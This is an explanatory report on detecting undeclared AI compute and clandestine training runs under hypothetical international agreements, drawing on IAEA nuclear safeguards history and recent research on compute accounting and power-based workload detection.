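# Detecting undeclared data centers and clandestine AI training programs

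## What counts as undeclared AI compute and how much of it matters

Undeclared AI compute is AI hardware, or a use of that hardware, that a state does not report even though an international agreement requires it to. Researchers study the problem as part of how rival governments could hold each other to limits on AI development. Most of this research has appeared since 2023, and it draws on the experience of nuclear inspectors, who learned that a state can pass every inspection of its declared sites while building something elsewhere.

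*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical bilateral agreement under which the United States and China check on each other. Suppose the agreement requires both to declare every training run (the process that creates an AI model) above a set size. Each government provides a list of its large data centers and the work done in them. Inspectors count the chips, review the logs and find that everything matches. Then analysts in one country start to suspect that the other is running a second program at an unlisted site.

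Clean inspections of declared sites can show that a declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is true, but not that it is complete, meaning that the state left nothing out. Similarly, an auditor who checks every entry in a company's ledger can establish that the entries are true and still miss income that was never entered. Even perfectly accurate inspections of the declared sites would leave an undeclared program as well hidden as before. To learn about completeness, the verifier (the rival state or international body that checks compliance) needs evidence from outside the declaration.

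### Chips, operations and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference for comparing AI chips. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the standard measure of a training run's size is the total number of FLOP it used.

Chips differ so widely in speed that counting chips or racks would badly distort an estimate of a state's total compute, so a verifier needs a common unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines one H100-equivalent (H100e) as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. By the chip figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), Nvidia's older A100 comes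 to about 0.3 H100e, Huawei's Ascend 910C to about 0.6, and the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, to about 164.

H100e measures how fast hardware can compute, while FLOP measures how much computation a job took. A small cluster (a set of chips connected so that they can share one job) can in principle do as much computation as a large one if it runs for long enough.

The same AI chips can be used for both training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. A state can therefore own many AI chips for ordinary commercial reasons, and owning them does not prove that it is secretly training a model.

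Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue for counting chips rather than the other inputs to a training run because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little physical space. AI chips are specialized, and frontier training needs thousands of them.

### Where undeclared compute can be

Baker and colleagues took a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their starting point and adapted it to AI. They split the verifier's task along the line between correctness and completeness. For declared activity, the verifier has to establish that the state really did the computing it describes and that the resulting models meet the rules. For undeclared activity, the verifier has to rule out two possibilities:

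- undeclared uses of known data centers, where the building and its chips are on the list but some of the work is not;
- hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that are on no list at all.

Baker and colleagues allow for a hidden cluster that is an undeclared part of a declared data center. They also treat chips in many locations as a single cluster if one party controls them, so splitting a cluster across sites does not exempt it from the rules.

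Verification can be split into checking that declared uses comply and checking that there are no undeclared uses. If both hold, every use complies. But a state that wants to cheat needs only one way to avoid detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared data centers and 20 percent at hidden ones. A state that cares only about avoiding discovery will build a hidden data center, and the regime will have about a 20 percent chance of catching it. Spending money to raise the detection rate at declared sites from 95 to 99 percent would barely improve that chance.

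Baker and colleagues present this weakest-link rule as an approximation. A hidden data center may cost far more than a falsified log, so a state might falsify logs to save money even if that is more likely to be discovered. A state might also split a violation between a declared site and a hidden one so that the compute used at each stays below the threshold. As a buffer against splitting, they propose halving the threshold for each part.

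The main ways to hide AI compute follow from the same division. A state can train a model inside a declared data center and log the work as something else. It can acquire chips outside the official count, for instance by smuggling, and install them in an unreported cluster. It can spread one run over many sites, each too small to need declaring. It can use clusters in other countries, held through shell companies. And it can put the hardware underground or on a military base, where it is hardest for outsiders to observe and for inspectors to reach.

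### Which limits are in force

"Undeclared" has no legal meaning until someone sets the size above which a state must declare AI compute. Proposed thresholds range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference.

Rahman describes two enacted laws whose requirements depend on training compute. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident reporting requirements on developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order came closer to a duty to declare. From October 2023, it required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP if they trained mainly on biological sequence data, but it ceased to have effect in January 2025. All three are domestic or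 regional rules aimed at developers, and none gives a rival government the right to see a list of training runs or search for runs missing from it.

The limits that fit two rival states exist only as a proposal. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance reporting, approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would also have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100e and house it in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

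Rahman gives training compute figures, some of them estimates, of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. All three models exceed the proposed ban's threshold. Only GPT-4 and GPT-5 exceed the European threshold, and none reaches California's.

As of early December 2026, no international agreement obliges states to declare AI chips or training runs. The United States and China have started to discuss AI risk, and after a summit in September the White House announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing advanced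 models before release, according to The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026). At their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged closer coordination on AI's security risks. The incident channel could one day carry notices of large training runs, but neither government has announced a duty to send them.

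### From chips to FLOP

To see what a limit means for someone searching for hardware, convert it into chips and days:

days = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × 86,400)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data and for each other. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs twice as fast as 16-bit. They call these settings realistic but optimistic, and it makes sense for a verifier to assume that the other side is competent. At these settings, an H100 performs 989 trillion useful operations per second, or about 8.5 × 10^19 over the 86,400 seconds in a day. This gives the following limits.

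| Limit | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (proposed treaty, reporting) | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (proposed treaty, ban) | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 20 years | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP (California SB 53) | 200 years | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days |

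With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, every entry would be two and a half times as long. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s, provides a rough check. At 16-bit precision, the formula gives 54 days at 50 percent utilization and 68 days at 40 percent. Meta's published record of hardware failures during the run covers 54 days, so the formula is in the right range.

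Scher and colleagues chose the draft treaty's hardware limit of 16 chips to fit its training limits, as the first column shows. Somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the reporting limit in a week, but would need two years to reach the level at which training is banned. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the hardware limit by accident. The calculation assumes each small cluster works alone, but Rahman argues that a determined developer could link many of them over ordinary internet connections.

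### The threshold sets the difficulty

A state that wants to finish a secret training run in 90 days needs about 13,000 H100s to pass 10^26 FLOP, about 1,300 to pass 10^25, and about 130 to pass 10^24. At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost roughly $400 million, $40 million and $4 million, respectively.

Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide because of their physical size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They call the prospects unclear at 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are hedged judgments rather than measured detection rates. Together with the 90-day figures, they still suggest that a verifier has a fair chance of finding a cluster big enough to break a 10^26 limit, an uncertain chance at 10^25, and a poor one at 10^24 unless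 it can track the chips or someone reveals the cluster.

Much of the disagreement over whether verification is feasible comes from this choice of scale. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They suggest that a threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would control clusters as small as 17 chips. Clusters that small are far harder to find, so Baker and colleagues' conclusion does not show that the treaty could be verified.

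A high limit is easier to police, but it may permit the training runs the agreement is meant to prevent. Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, which makes it hard to say how much hidden compute a verifier could safely miss. Scher and colleagues set their ban below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms, to leave a margin for better ones. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the hidden cluster that could train it in 90 days would shrink from 13,000 H100s to 130. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware.

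## How nuclear inspectors learned to search for undeclared sites

The IAEA is the United Nations body that checks whether states keep their nuclear programs peaceful. Until 1991, its inspectors mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Then Iraq turned out to have built a second, secret program, and the agency had to learn how to look for what states had not declared.

### What inspectors checked before 1991

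Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except five recognized nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, known as safeguards. Inspectors monitor plutonium, which forms inside reactors, and uranium, which becomes usable in a bomb after enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from its natural 0.7 percent to around 90 percent. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium is the hardest step in making a weapon. Both materials are fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

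A state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard contract between the agency and an NPT member, declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of roughly enough of the most sensitive material for one weapon, such as 8 kg of plutonium. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert that much from a facility under these safeguards.

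The same agreements did little to check whether states' declarations were complete. Experts whom Baker surveyed think the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. The experts also think the negotiators doubted that most states could build a full nuclear fuel cycle alone, considered far-reaching inspections politically unacceptable, and knew of no good method for finding hidden plants. Baker warns that the experts cite little evidence for these explanations.

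The agency did have the authority to call for special inspections, which go beyond the routine ones, but it had never done so, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 account by two former inspectors, Davis and Kay. They found no record of any NPT member asking for a special inspection in Iraq or supplying data that would justify one. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, even though the negotiators had relied on those services for warnings.

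### Iraq's program beside the inspected reactors

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited two research reactors at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear center. After Israel bombed another reactor there in 1981, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment. From 1982 its engineers built several generations of enrichment equipment at Tuwaitha while inspectors continued to visit the reactors. The inspectors were responsible for the declared nuclear material, and the equipment was in other buildings.

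Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, which turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. Uranium-235 curves more sharply than the common uranium-238 because it is slightly lighter, so the two can be collected at different points. The United States had used the method for its first atomic bombs, and Iraq started from unclassified American data.

Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent specialists all thought the method was too inefficient for anyone to choose, which Davis and Kay call a major error. They had not allowed for modern computer controls, with which Iraqi engineers aimed to keep the machines running more than half the time. The method also needed no controlled goods. Any research laboratory could buy the vacuum parts and electronics. Iraq ordered the huge iron cores of its magnets from European foundries in a rough shape that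 would not arouse suspicion, then machined them at home. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have been enough to alert someone.

The discovery came in stages, partly by luck. During the Gulf War in early 1991, analysts thought Tarmiya, a large complex north of Baghdad, might be a missile or centrifuge plant. A US plane that had been diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, and the analysts concluded that the building was important.

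The ceasefire required Iraq to declare all its programs for weapons of mass destruction and gave UN teams, in theory, unlimited access. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq's declaration of April 27, 1991 covered only nuclear material already reported under its safeguards agreement. The first inspection team reached Tarmiya in May. It found a 175-megawatt substation and rows of transformers around an 80-by-120-meter hall, but no separators. During that visit, a defector left Iraq and described working as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project. His testimony made the layout much easier to interpret.

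Inspectors still needed to find the machines, which Iraq kept moving by truck. Every inspection with six or more hours' notice failed. On June 28 a team arrived unannounced at a military compound near Fallujah. Guards refused to let the team search but let some members climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other members drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired shots. Iraq then declared its enrichment programs.

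Davis and Kay estimated that the whole nuclear program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years. At Tarmiya, 8 of a planned 70 separators were running when the plant was bombed. The full plant could have made 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. It had produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 percent. Iraq was still some way from a weapon, but it had built an industrial program that no outside body recognized, despite its size, because nobody was looking for a plant of that kind.

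### Checking completeness in South Africa and North Korea

The agency soon gained practice by checking two other states' declarations for gaps. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after secretly building six nuclear bombs and taking them apart. Inspectors went through years of operating records from its enrichment plants, estimated how much enriched uranium the plants should have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs, and the government opened the former weapons sites. Baker notes that the agency learned from this cooperation what it takes to verify that a state has no undeclared facilities. But it was an easy test, because South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed.

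North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples at the declared site. The mixture of isotopes in separated plutonium changes predictably with time, so a laboratory can estimate when the separation took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Inspectors could tell from this that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium was missing or where it was. The United States then supplied satellite images of two suspected waste sites that North Korea had not declared. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused.

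### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and the two years it was meant to take. The agency divided the resulting measures by whether they needed new legal authority. Existing agreements allowed it to ask for design information earlier, use satellite imagery and take environmental samples. An IAEA bulletin also lists more unannounced inspections and remote monitoring of nuclear material among these measures. Other measures, such as information about, and access to, every part of a state's nuclear fuel cycle, required a new agreement.

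Environmental sampling changed the search more than any other early measure. Work with uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles that settle on walls, floors and clothing. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a particle with far more must have come from enriched material. Cleaning rarely removes every particle, so a sample can reveal work that ended years earlier. In 2003 Iran substantially renovated a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran before it let inspectors take samples there. The laboratory still found enriched uranium, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

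The agency's governing board approved the new agreement, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997 (IAEA 1999). It expanded what a state must declare to include uranium mines, centrifuge factories, closed nuclear facilities, research that uses no nuclear material, and ordinary buildings on nuclear sites. If inspectors find an unreported centrifuge workshop, the omission is itself evidence, because the state had a duty to report it.

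The protocol also lets inspectors visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. Beyond the declared places, they can ask to go almost anywhere in the country to resolve a suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls such a visit a challenge inspection. Baker explains that the agency's version has limits. Inspectors at an undeclared place start with environmental samples, and may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example at a neighboring site.

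Each state decides whether to adopt the protocol. By 2023 more than half of the NPT members without nuclear weapons had done so, but many had not. The agency reports that a state has no undeclared facilities only if the state has adopted the protocol.

### From single facilities to the whole state

The agency traditionally planned its inspections facility by facility, but since the 1990s it has increasingly evaluated each state as a whole. Analysts list every technically plausible route by which the state could get material for a weapon, whether by diverting declared fuel, misusing a declared plant, or building a secret chain of plants from mine to metal. The list includes obsolete methods that would still work, which addresses the mistake over electromagnetic separation. Analysts then break each route into steps and identify the signs each step would leave, such as purchases, a heavy power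 supply, escaping particles or specialists who stop publishing. These signs are indicators, meaning observations that are more likely if the hidden activity exists than if it does not.

The result guides where inspectors spend their time. In Baker's example, a state with no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel needs fewer checks on its nuclear waste, so inspectors can put more effort into its enrichment plants. The agency had written such plans for 62 states by the end of 2017. Figures from Hiroshima for Peace add up to 133 states with comprehensive agreements by June 2022.

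The evaluations remain slow and depend on outside help. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force. Baker finds that the agency has no process for finding undeclared facilities as thorough as its checks on declared ones. Leads come mainly from national intelligence agencies, which share them voluntarily, and Baker judges these tips irreplaceable. The agency in turn adds credibility, because a government may doubt a rival's satellite photograph or suspect a forged document, but a refused inspection or an unexplained uranium particle is harder to dismiss.

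### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

Three secret sites from the 2000s show how this worked. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a nuclear facility at Natanz. Commercial satellite images soon showed large underground halls. The agency's inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found a centrifuge enrichment plant under construction. Construction had begun around 2001, a year or two before the announcement. The rules that applied to Iran at the time required it to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran could therefore argue that it did not yet have to declare the plant, although its earlier centrifuge tests with undeclared uranium did break its safeguards agreement.

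Iran built a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and told the agency about it in September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had known about the site for some time. They published little about how they had found it. The plant's size was one sign of its purpose, since about 3,000 centrifuges are too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for a bomb. Iran said the project began in the second half of 2007, but the agency had satellite images that showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Tunneling alone, however, is not enough to establish what a site is for.

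Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor, stayed hidden from the agency the longest. US officials later said that Syria had started building a reactor there around 2001 with North Korean help. Israeli and US intelligence identified it, partly from photographs taken inside the building, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. The United States briefed the agency seven months later. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but inspectors who visited in June 2008 still found uranium particles. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor.

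Syria's explanations supplied further evidence. Baker recounts that Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the agency that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The commission also stopped the deliveries after the bombing. Baker argues from this case that reporting duties help even when a state lies, because inspectors have more to check when the lie is detailed.

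An opposition group or intelligence services, rather than the agency's own inspections, first found each of the three sites. Inspectors then established what each site was. Neither Iran nor Syria had an Additional Protocol in force when these sites were revealed, so the cases mostly show how the older system performed. Iran had applied the protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, a period that may overlap with the early digging at Fordow.

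Baker's review, which covers the record up to 2023, finds no known major failure in states with both agreements, but it also calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work. In Iran, inspectors used the protocol's powers to take swipe samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which foreign governments had pointed out. They found processed uranium at all three. This was a success, but the agency could not learn the details because Iran cooperated only partly.

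### Iran since June 2025

Events in Iran have since shown how quickly a verifier can lose its knowledge of a nuclear program. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for new inspections in September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

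The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated June 4, reports that Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but that inspectors reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant during the period covered. The agency estimated that when the first attacks began, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. That contains as much as 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for one weapon. The agency had verified nearly all of this stock before the attacks, but can no longer confirm its size or location. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but images cannot show what the vehicles carried.

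The IAEA's most recent report, from November 13, 2026, is confidential. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, so inspectors cannot check this declared plant any better than a secret one.

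Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The question of undeclared sites predates the war. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA's June report states that without it there can be no credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

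### What carries over to AI

A verifier searching for undeclared compute could adopt much of this method. It could list every way a state might obtain and run enough AI chips, and identify the visible signs each would leave. Broad and cheap sources such as satellite images and purchase records could narrow the search, and challenge inspections could then investigate any remaining suspicions. Inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared places from the start. The nuclear agency waited six years after the discoveries in Iraq for a model agreement that gave it this right, and then had to persuade states to adopt it one by one.

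Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI development would mostly resemble ones that nuclear inspectors managed. That preparation means developing ways to check chips at an acceptable price without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that states can strengthen later. But the argument mainly concerns what inspectors can learn once they have access to the hardware. The nuclear record mostly supports relying on intelligence services and insiders to find hidden hardware.

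There is also a reason to trust that record less for AI. Baker argues that few successful nuclear weapons programs can have stayed secret, partly because states want rivals to know about their weapons, which deter only if others believe they exist. A secretly trained AI model could be useful for research or hacking without being announced, so a lack of known cheating would be weaker evidence that nobody had cheated.

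Verifiers would also have less time to find a secret training run than inspectors had to find nuclear sites. Al Kibar stood for years before anyone acted, and Iran's plants became known before they had produced material for a bomb. The secret training run considered earlier would take 90 days. Acquiring the chips and constructing the building would take longer, giving a verifier a better chance of detecting the project, but once the run ends, the state can copy the finished model to a few storage drives and move it anywhere.

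States rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so finding a hidden one is strong evidence of a weapons program. Finding a building full of AI chips proves much less, because the chips also have ordinary uses. A duty to register clusters, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would partly solve this problem. An unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever it was computing, so inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model on it.

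The largest gap in applying these methods to AI is that computation leaves no physical trace comparable to a uranium particle. Swipe samples from Kalaye Electric exposed nuclear work that Iran had already ended and tried to conceal. But a chip that has trained a frontier model is physically much like one that has answered customers' questions. Its heat and power use stop when it does, and an operator can delete or falsify the logs. To learn what an AI chip did last year, an inspector would need a trustworthy record made while it was running.

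## Hidden training inside declared data centers

The easiest way to train a secret model is probably to use a declared data center and lie about part of its work. The verifier has already counted the chips, the electricity use has an ordinary explanation, and nobody has to smuggle anything or construct a building.

The operator can log a training run as inference, as scientific computing such as weather simulation, or as idle time. It can also report one large run as many small ones, each below the reporting limit. False claims of idle time are the easiest to disprove, because a working chip draws several times the power of an idle one. The other false claims are harder to expose, since the chips are busy and only the description of the work is false.

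### Compute accounting

One check on such lies is what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator declares every job, and the verifier re-runs a sample of the jobs to confirm that they took as much computing as the operator said. The verifier then compares the total with what the chips could have done:

unexplained FLOP = (chips × hours × FLOP per chip-hour) − (sum of the checked jobs)

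Anything left over is either idle time, which sensors such as power meters should confirm, or undeclared work.

A site with 100,000 H100s can perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year at the rate calculated earlier, 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day. If the verifier's measurements are accurate only to within 5 percent, about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year could go to secret work undetected. A hidden run using all of that compute would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 23 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in under eight months.

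| Share of capacity unaccounted for | Equivalent in full-time chips | Hidden FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 0.03 percent | 30 | 9.4 × 10^23 |

The verifier would have to account for 99.7 percent of the site's capacity to rule out a 10^25 run over a year. Because the error is a percentage of declared capacity, the amount a state could hide grows with the amount it declares.

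Random errors would partly cancel over a year, but a steady bias would not, and an operator can create one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much hidden work would remain possible under a perfect, tamper-proof power meter. The energy used per operation is not fixed. On Nvidia's A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format, and it varied twofold even within one 16-bit format. An operator can therefore run the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work, and the total will look the same as if the declared work alone had been run less efficiently.

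The energy saved and the machine time that the declared work leaves free both limit the hidden work. More declared work provides more cover but leaves less free time, so the verifier's worst case occurs when declared work fills 42 percent of capacity. The hidden work could then reach 1.16 times the chip's entire capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. This bound assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed still hid at least 0.41 of capacity.

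The bound falls to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions considered, which include re-running the declared work under observed operating conditions. The 5 percent error in the example is therefore close to the best calculated for power measurement. If the A100 result also held for H100s, an operator could still hide 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP a year at the 100,000-chip site.

### How training differs from inference

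Instead of measuring how much computing took place, a verifier can try to recognize what kind it was. In a training step, the model processes some data (the forward pass), the chips work out how each of its internal numbers, or weights, should change (the backward pass), and an optimizer applies the changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. This leads to differences in three kinds of measurement:

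- Power: chips that train together compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, in a cycle of about a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because customers' requests come and go.
- Network traffic: after each step, groups of training chips typically exchange corrections about as large as the model itself. A chatbot mostly receives and sends text.
- Memory: training has to store the corrections and the optimizer's own data in addition to the weights.

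Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier used five seconds of current to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of three disguises it had not been trained on, but only 48 to 88 percent of the fourth, which mixed small training updates into a large amount of ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power caused by the optimizer raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

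The chips' built-in sensors can also help detect hidden training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine readings, such as temperature and memory use, once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. They identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. Their method also requires hardware that stops the operator from forging the readings, whereas an outside sensor controlled by the verifier avoids that problem.

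Both classifiers are weakest against disguises that nobody anticipated. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording signatures of the permitted work and investigating anything that does not match, although they were unsure how much the signatures would vary. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using an H200 and a small language model. A detector trained only on inference and idle time flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows containing training, including training under five disguises. It also found all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds.

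The detector's weak point is its reference recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the detector learns to treat training as normal and does not flag it later. Inspectors can test the detector by running a known training job, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted reference.

The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for many chips raising alarms together, as they should during a large hidden training run.

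A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched simulated power data for the one-second rhythm of training. Their method found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of those observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, this disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. A state with plenty of declared chips might accept that increase. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm, and nobody has yet tried the method on measurements from a real multi-chip facility.

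Reinforcement learning, now a major part of frontier training, blurs the distinction between training and inference. A model produces many attempts at a task, software scores them, and an update makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing. If the operator runs this step on separate chips, those chips will look as if they are serving customers, because they are doing the same kind of work.

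Some indirect signs of training remain, because the chips that produce the attempts regularly need fresh copies of the weights and send their output to other chips instead of to customers. But the H200 experiments used conventional fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so their detection rates do not apply here. An agreement would also have to state whether the attempts count toward a run's total FLOP. If they do not, an operator could truthfully report most of a large training run as inference.

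### Runs split into small jobs

A monitor that recognizes training can still miss a large run if it is split into jobs small enough to be exempt. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this with bank customers who split a large deposit to avoid a report. In their scenario, a developer rents chips from cloud companies and either splits a run into consecutive jobs, spreads it over several accounts working in parallel, or disguises it as something else.

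They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. These companies know their customers, record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic, and may share reports on large jobs. Detection then takes two steps:

1. The company labels each job. Unless the customer has declared it as training, the company compares its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a first threshold of 10^24, so that the pieces of a split run still show up.
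2. For each customer, the company adds up the suspect jobs that follow one another, and those that run in parallel and exchange large amounts of data. If a combined total or speed exceeds the limit, inspectors take a closer look.

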